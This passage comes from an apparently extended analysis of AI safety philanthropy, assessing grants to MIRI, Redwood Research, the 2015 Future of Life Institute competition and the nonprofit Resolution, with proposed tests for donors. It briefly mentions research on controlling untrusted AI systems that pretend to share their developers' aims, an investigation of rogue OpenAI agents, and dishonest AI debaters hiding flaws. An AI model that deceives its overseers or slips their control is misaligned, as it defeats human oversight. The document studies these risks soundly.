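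MIRI then changed its purpose. Its new chief executive, Malo (2024), explained in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that since 2023 it had mainly been trying to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans. Its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had responded to their warnings better than they expected. He described this as the latest in a long series of changes. MIRI had started in 2000 aiming to build such AI as quickly as possible, and had since worked on the alignment problem, on building a community and on two different research programmes.

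An organisation that drops a failed plan behaves better than one that keeps raising money for it. But a donor who had judged MIRI's mathematicians knew little about how well it would influence governments. In a footnote to Malo's announcement, a colleague disagreed with the change and argued that MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term. The donor should treat an organisation that changes course this much as a new applicant. Donors to OpenAI had reason to do the same when it set up a company.

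Donors had little chance to act on any of this. MIRI relied partly on generous gifts from 2020 and 2021 until it launched its first fundraiser in six years (MIRI, 2025). Some donors who gave for research in 2020 may therefore have paid for political work in 2024, which general support allows. A donor who would object to this should pay in yearly instalments, or agree beforehand what happens to unspent money if the mission changes.

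The new work needs different tests. MIRI reported a bestselling book, millions of views for interviews with its authors, and members of Congress who said the book had influenced their thinking. It thought it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence, and had spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned from it. Sales and views are weak evidence, rather like paper counts, because an organisation can partly buy attention. If a government that MIRI does not advise proposed something close to MIRI's draft treaty, that would be much stronger evidence.

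One MIRI employee wrote in the comments on MIRI (2025) that small, clear projects had worked out more often than large or vague ones. A donor could use this to choose which MIRI project to fund, if MIRI accepts money for a single project.

### Redwood Research

Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models, started in 2021. By October it had ten staff and a board that included Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy gave it $10 million that year, when outsiders had little to judge it by except the founders' reputations, and another $10 million in 2022. About a third of Redwood's money paid for an office it shared with other organisations.

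In its first large project, Redwood tried to make an AI system avoid one type of harmful output almost without exception. In September 2022 its staff wrote that they had fallen well short of that target. A leading conference still accepted a paper about the project, so a donor who counted papers would have recorded a success. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised Redwood, thought the reviewers had most liked a feature that Redwood had added somewhat arbitrarily.

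In 2023, a group of critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They thought it had done some useful research, but too little for roughly $21 million. It had few experienced machine learning researchers, had changed direction several times and had lost about ten people, many of them in layoffs. Two conferences had each accepted one of its papers, and much of its other work was unpublished. Some reviewers of the critics' draft had seen part of the unpublished work and thought it was generally worse than the published work. The critics calculated that Redwood received 3.5 times as much money a year as a well-known academic centre for AI safety, and did not think its output was 3.5 times better. They admitted that Redwood compared better if they counted only the centre's researchers who worked on the most severe risks.

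They also argued that the first project's failure was predictable, since hundreds of researchers had tried similar things for almost a decade. Redwood's chief executive, Thomas, replied that his team had read that research and consulted experts before starting. He agreed that the team had made important mistakes but disagreed that it had misunderstood the field, and he called Redwood a young organisation "making an unusual bet".

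Steinhardt's reply is more useful to a donor. He pointed out that people can call any ambitious failure obvious afterwards, and that colleagues had advised him against many of his own most successful projects. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had been slow to notice that its methods weren't working. After the first paper, it spent several months on simpler versions of the problem when one or two months should have been enough. He also thought better of one founder's research ability than the critics did, and some of them changed their minds after reading his comment. A donor can measure how long a team takes to abandon a method that isn't working, and expect it to be quicker on the next project.

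Redwood later became much more influential. Coefficient Giving credits it with pioneering research on controlling AI systems that people can't trust, and on systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. OpenAI chose Redwood to help with the Hugging Face investigation. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices with two researchers from METR, another nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

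OpenAI's decision is better evidence than Coefficient Giving's praise, because OpenAI had other specialists to choose from and did not need to justify a grant. It mainly shows that OpenAI trusted Redwood's staff to understand AI agents that had got out of control. Redwood's published ideas could still be wrong, and a company may also prefer an investigator it expects to get on with. The best evidence would be findings from outside researchers who had used Redwood's methods.

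The later grants are much weaker evidence. The $36.6 million of November 2025 and the more than $70 million recommended in 2026 came from the funder that had backed Redwood from the beginning, so the funder was partly judging its own earlier grants.

A donor who wrote in 2021 that they would stop funding Redwood when its first project failed would have left before the work that made it influential. They might have stayed if they had instead written that they would stop paying for the project, then judge the team on how quickly it found something better. But the patient rule is easy to prefer in hindsight, and a donor who forgives every failed project will keep paying organisations that never find anything. The page should therefore include a limit, such as no renewal after a second large project fails for the same reason as the first.

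Redwood's later success doesn't prove the critics wrong about 2023. They had suggested that funders might have done more good by expanding existing laboratories and supporting a wider variety of new ones, and nobody knows what those laboratories would have produced with $20 million.

### Checking the grants of 2015

Few funders publish what became of their early grants in AI safety. Open Philanthropy did so for a competition that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran in 2015 with money from Elon Musk. Nearly 300 teams applied. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought $6 million would leave too many good proposals unfunded (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute grant*, 2015). The competition then supported 37 projects.

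In its 2015 explanation, Open Philanthropy said the main risk was that the research might turn out to be useless for AI safety. It planned to track papers and conference presentations, and warned that it did not expect to be able to say with confidence how successful the projects were. That was honest, but it meant that no result would have counted as failure.

Open Philanthropy reviewed the projects a year and a half after they started. The Future of Life Institute reported that the researchers had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy presented these numbers as a rough sign of how many researchers had come across ideas about AI safety, and a donor can conclude about that much from them.

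Open Philanthropy then tried to assess what its own money had achieved. About eight projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute. Six of them seemed to have gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. This 75% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because it is based on the researchers' own reports of their first year and because "fairly well" is a low standard for a donor who makes long-odds bets in the hope of rare, large successes.

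Open Philanthropy also became less sure what would have happened without its money. In 2015 it had thought the competition would have been very unlikely to fund the extra projects otherwise. In the review it thought it plausible that some would have gone ahead anyway, with smaller grants for the others.

Some of Open Philanthropy's evidence was nearly circular. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, sat on the selection panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and the panel eventually funded four of them. Open Philanthropy took this as a sign that his presence had helped. But he was on the panel whose approval was supposed to confirm his judgement, and the panel made its decisions before anyone had done the research.

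The most useful finding was Open Philanthropy's increased worry that some researchers might describe their existing work as AI safety to win a grant, then carry on as before. Those researchers could publish good papers and attend every workshop, so neither count would reveal the problem. A donor can look for it by comparing the new papers with those the same people published in the three years before the grant, and asking a specialist which new papers the researchers would probably have written anyway.

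## A worked judgement: the 160 million dollar grant to Resolution

Resolution, the alignment nonprofit that received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, is harder to judge than MIRI or Redwood because its outcome is not yet known.

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of AISI, the UK institute behind the Alignment Project, announced Resolution in June 2026 under the name Sequent. His six co-founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. According to the launch post, the organisation aimed to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if its approach showed promise. It wanted 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them in Berkeley.

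Coefficient Giving, Resolution's only funder for now, made the grant in July. Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution can count on $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on its need for computing power. Resolution was weeks old, so the funder had to rely on a plan and on what the founders had done elsewhere.

### The plan

AI companies learn whether a model is safe mostly by testing it, but a model can pass its tests and behave badly elsewhere. Irving gave an example in a podcast interview with Reed of 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, recorded on 29 June 2026. In about 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model was fairly good at answering factual questions without saying racist things. When a team at DeepMind trained it to write poetry too, it would readily write appalling poems about racism. Irving fears a more dangerous surprise of this kind when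 AI systems become more capable than people, because all the evidence so far comes from weaker systems.

Resolution is looking for reasons for confidence that would still hold after that change. One would be a better theory of how training shapes a neural network. Another would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's risk of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level with enough training time and data. Resolution hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, then use experiments to bring real training closer to those assumptions. No such proof exists for neural networks themselves, and Resolution isn't trying to find one.

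AI systems would do much of the work. The founders think theory suits AI systems because checking a proof is easier than telling whether a safety experiment is misleading. People would still choose the definitions and decide which theorems are worth proving. Irving describes success fairly concretely. Resolution would find an obstacle to some training method, show in a simplified setting that one version of the method fails and another works, and persuade an AI company to try the second version.

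He argues that the companies do hardly any theory, so even a modest success would add something they lack. Theory is less neglected outside the companies. Two other nonprofits, ARC and Simplex, are expanding their theoretical work, and RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, brings together researchers from cryptography and other fields who also want precise definitions of safety and mechanisms with provable properties. A donor to Resolution is therefore paying mainly for its size and its use of AI.

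A month before the launch, two of the founders, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped to write *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2026), which warns about this use of AI. Irving explained in the interview that a company that accidentally trains a weak model will notice and try again, but a mistake in alignment may stay hidden until the model is strong enough to do great damage. While the mistake is hidden, researchers and their AI assistants can't learn from it. The founders deserve credit for publishing this objection. Their answer so far is to study how automation could fail while trying to make it work, and they admit that they aren't confident it will work in time.

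Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that the hard part of alignment research is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. AI can help suggest precise versions, but he did not expect it to replace human judgement of them within 18 months of March 2026. If he is right, Resolution should spend heavily on senior theorists first and on computing later. Checking proofs won't remove the difficulty, because a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and someone still has to decide whether those assumptions describe a real AI system. So if AI assistants write proofs fifty times faster, Resolution may just have that many more proofs to judge.

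Failure is also hard to define, because Resolution would count evidence that alignment is difficult as a success. Irving's comparison with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, suggests a standard. Some of that field's most famous results show that a whole class of proofs cannot settle whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. These results are valuable because people might otherwise attempt those proofs. If Resolution reports a negative result, a donor can ask whether it rules out a method that AI companies use or plan to use, and which one.

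### What the founders' earlier work shows

Irving's best-known safety research is on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In 2018, he and colleagues proposed a scheme in which two AI systems debate whether an answer is right and a human judge decides who won. As *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains, each debater can pick out a flaw in the other's argument, then focus on smaller parts of that flaw until the remaining question is simple enough for the judge. If one system claims that a 10,000-line program is harmless, its opponent can point to the one line that deletes the user's files, and the judge needs to read only that line.

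The idea had some mathematical support. A judge who can solve only problems in P, roughly those that a computer can solve quickly, could in principle supervise debates on any problem in PSPACE. This class almost certainly contains much harder problems, such as working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that early work assumed AI systems could already solve these problems, and argues that research on supervision should focus on learning. Resolution's founders similarly warn that debate is useless if training never leads a model to debate honestly, even when honesty is the best strategy.

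Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired at OpenAI, found another problem by having people debate physics questions in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could give a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the judge had little reason to agree. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A 2025 version of debate avoids it for questions that divide into parts in a sufficiently stable way, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proposes rules with a stronger guarantee. Even so, Irving said in June 2026 that nobody had a good solution.

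Results since then are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after questioning a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But according to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), most of the favourable findings come from experiments in which the judge could not see the reference material, so the judge's need for help was artificial. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main result in its title. That result is a problem for debate as a training method, because people can't judge millions of debates and a company would want AI judges for most of them.

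Other researchers have spent eight years testing and repairing debate, which is good evidence that Irving can start a line of research worth pursuing, but weaker evidence that he can turn one into a method companies can rely on. When the host of AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) asked what had happened to debate, Irving said he was still building up towards it. He does have practical experience. Resolution credits him with an important early role in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main alignment technique today, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. A donor could also ask to read a document he says he wrote in early 2019 arguing that language was enough to reach human-level AI.

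Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. His subject, singular learning theory, starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) can produce the same behaviour. For example, if a tiny model multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, setting them to 2 and 3 gives the same output as setting them to 1 and 6, because only the product matters.

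The theory measures how complex a solution really is by the volume V of nearby settings whose error is within ε of the best. As ε gets smaller, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup>, where λ is the "learning coefficient". Two parameters that each mattered separately would give λ = 1. In the tiny model, λ is ½, the usual value for a single parameter, because only the product of *a* and *b* has any effect.

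Researchers at Timaeus estimate such coefficients for parts of real networks, for instance to track how components specialise during training. The founders hope developers will be able to use this work to decide when to intervene in training. It can't be used to decide what a model ought to learn, but the founders think debate could help with that. This is their main example of why the two groups belong in one organisation.

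Several of these papers have passed review by specialists at selective venues. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites two papers from leading machine learning conferences, one from Timaeus at ICLR in 2025 and one that Murfet co-wrote at ICML in 2026. An economics paper, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), cites work by Murfet and his colleagues, so there is at least some interest beyond AI.

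A donor can be confident that Irving and Murfet do good research, but has much less evidence that companies will adopt it. The founders concede in the launch post that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies train their largest models.

### Who is in charge, and who has a stake

A few research directors report to Irving and have wide freedom over topics, culture and hiring. This could preserve what works in small teams, but it leaves Irving to settle any conflict between the directors over money. Neither the launch post nor the grant announcement names a board. Before giving a large sum, a second donor should ask who could overrule or dismiss Irving.

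Alex Holness-Tofts, another founder, has the most relevant administrative experience in the published biographies. According to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, he led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project. Timaeus was also a working organisation before it merged with Resolution. But after the grant, Resolution was still advertising for a chief operating officer in Astral Codex Ten. In MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*, the tasks he suggests for people he might mentor include a management handbook for researchers new to leading teams and a better system for allocating computing power, both of which an organisation with $160 million needs soon.

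The donor should also ask about personal ties. Coefficient Giving names the staff who recommended its latest grants to Redwood and to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, but not those who recommended Resolution's. Jake Mendel, one of the two who recommended the Redwood grant, wrote a 2023 paper with Murfet, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) cites. Mendel may have had nothing to do with Resolution's grant, and a co-author can be a well-informed judge. But a donor who treats the grant as an independent opinion needs to know whether he was involved.

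Resolution chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that it could raise the alarm if it found only obstacles. Its funder has an indirect link to one of them, because Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. By then he and Cari Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large profit would go to philanthropy rather than to them, but their philanthropy still has more to spend if Anthropic does well. Resolution also depends on companies for access to their best models. It would help to have a written promise that no funder or company can delay a publication, except when someone could misuse the results.

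Resolution's founders offered one critic a research job but withdrew the offer shortly after he signed, because they feared his public political opinions would put off other recruits. He says Irving was thinking especially of academics who are new to alignment. The critic considers the withdrawal a bad sign for an organisation that needs unusual ideas, and no longer recommends working there. Some people who discussed the case agreed with him, and others thought the founders had good reason to be careful. By his account, the founders already had some sense that he was controversial, so they should have settled the question before making the offer.

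He also worries that AI systems built to automate alignment research could speed up AI development in general. A donor should take this seriously whatever they think of the dispute, because much the same tools could be used for both kinds of work. Resolution promises to publish openly and quickly by default, after a review for possible misuse, but doesn't say who will carry out the review.

### The size, terms and speed of the grant

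Coefficient Giving says it wants to "bet big from the start" where it has high conviction, and gives Resolution as its example. Its announcement doesn't give an estimated chance of success, a budget or the period the money covers. When the same funder gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it published reviewers' comments and its own doubts. It may have equally careful reasons for this grant, but other donors can't assess them.

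The usual reasons for a large grant, recruitment and the cost of computing, apply here. The founders add that companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with a group that can't afford strong security, and that one organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects.

If Resolution averages 50 staff over two years and each costs $500,000 a year including overheads, it will spend roughly $50 million on staff. That leaves $58 million of the guaranteed money for computing, grants to other researchers and any later years. A donor would still need to ask whether Irving's approach needs most of that for computing, or whether a lack of good research questions is the main limit.

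While AISI, Irving's previous employer, was choosing projects for the Alignment Project, he wrote that about 100 applications were very promising and that the fund was £13–17 million short. AISI eventually funded 60. Supporting another 40 at the same average cost would have taken about £18 million ($24 million), less than a sixth of the grant to Resolution. Forty small projects would not have given anyone a large team or a shared computing budget, but they would have tested more people's ideas, and Irving himself says that little has been tried in alignment.

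Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives another reason to start small. It says that many of the funder's most important grantees didn't look important at first, and that its first grant to what became the MATS training programme was $250,000. A funder that found it hard to spot its best grantees early should be cautious about committing $160 million to one organisation. However, Irving and Murfet had far longer records than the founders of a new training programme usually have.

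Neither published condition on the $52 million depends on what the research finds. This avoids pushing theorists towards easy results, but it also means that other donors will learn little about what the first part of the grant achieved from the release of the second. If the hiring condition is only a headcount, the merger with Timaeus would help to meet it without showing that Resolution can attract anyone new. A better condition would require Resolution to finish a test of whether AI assistance makes its research faster without making it less reliable, and to publish the result either way.

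The speed is easier to defend. Most of the evidence about Irving and Murfet was public and years old, so six weeks was long enough to read it and call their former colleagues. It was hardly long enough for outside specialists to examine half a dozen research areas. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years. With a deadline that close, a single payment is the better choice in the earlier staged-funding example if the plan has a 10% chance of success, but a pilot is better if the chance is 5%. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, and hope that at least one of several will.

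On the public evidence, Coefficient Giving had good reason to back these founders quickly and generously in July, perhaps with $40 million to employ 30 people and buy computing power for two years. But the published reasons don't justify guaranteeing $108 million before anyone had tested the AI-assisted research the plan depends on.

### What has changed since July

By the time it advertised for a chief operating officer, Resolution had nearly 30 staff, many of whom presumably came with the merger. It has also formed a team to continue the kind of research that MIRI called Agent Foundations. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists five members, including Scott Garrabrant, whose public work at MIRI continued after its main project failed. The team is studying what a concept is and when one agent should trust another, and is working on better foundations for game theory.

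In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers thought this agenda was unlikely to help if deep learning transformed society soon. The funder now thinks that may happen, and its money is again paying for the agenda. Gillen largely shares the advisers' doubt. He writes that his team's work, like most AI safety work in his opinion, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that it isn't clear how much AI will speed up the research. Funding the team makes sense as insurance in case Irving's forecast is too early. But a donor who gives because time is short should know that part of the money supports research that will probably take a long time.

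Gillen's team also worried that Resolution might speed up AI in general, but joined after guessing that it would use existing systems without improving them. They don't want their decision to count as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. Their reservations make the decision better evidence than uncritical praise would be, though Resolution now pays them.

New papers on debate and singular learning theory appeared in October and November 2026. If Resolution's staff helped write any of them, a donor should ask when the work began. A paper published within five months of the grant probably started at AISI, Timaeus or a university. It would add to the founders' track record, but it could not show that the July decision was right.

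### What should move a second donor

The tests in this table are this reference's own proposals. They don't come from Resolution or Coefficient Giving.

| By | Should raise confidence | Should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | Two theorists with no ties to Resolution use one of its definitions in their own work | Its main papers continue what the founders were doing before June 2026 |
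| Mid-2027 | Outside mathematicians check 30 AI-assisted results, chosen at random, and find at most three that are wrong or pointless | Resolution can't say how often its AI systems make mistakes |
| Mid-2027 | It has a board that could dismiss Irving, and a second funder | Nobody outside can tell who supervises him |
| Mid-2028 | An AI company changes how it trains models because of a result, and its staff can say what they would have done otherwise | Companies praise the research but change nothing |
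| Mid-2028 | Two of its teams produce a result that neither could have reached alone | The teams publish separately, as they could have in separate organisations |
| Mid-2028 | Researchers elsewhere drop a method because of an obstacle that Resolution found | Its negative results rule out only methods that nobody was using |

The first test uses Irving's own estimate. He told 80,000 Hours that a good mathematical model of how capable AI systems reason might take six months or a year if the right definitions are fairly simple. The random check matters most in 2027, because extra money for computing is wasted if the results it produces are unreliable. A change in how a company trains its models would be the strongest evidence, because no theory nonprofit had brought one about when Resolution started.

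Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2029. A donor who agrees with him can't wait for the later tests and should decide in 2027. Anyone who expects slower progress loses little by waiting for both sets of results, because Coefficient Giving has already paid for the work that will produce them.
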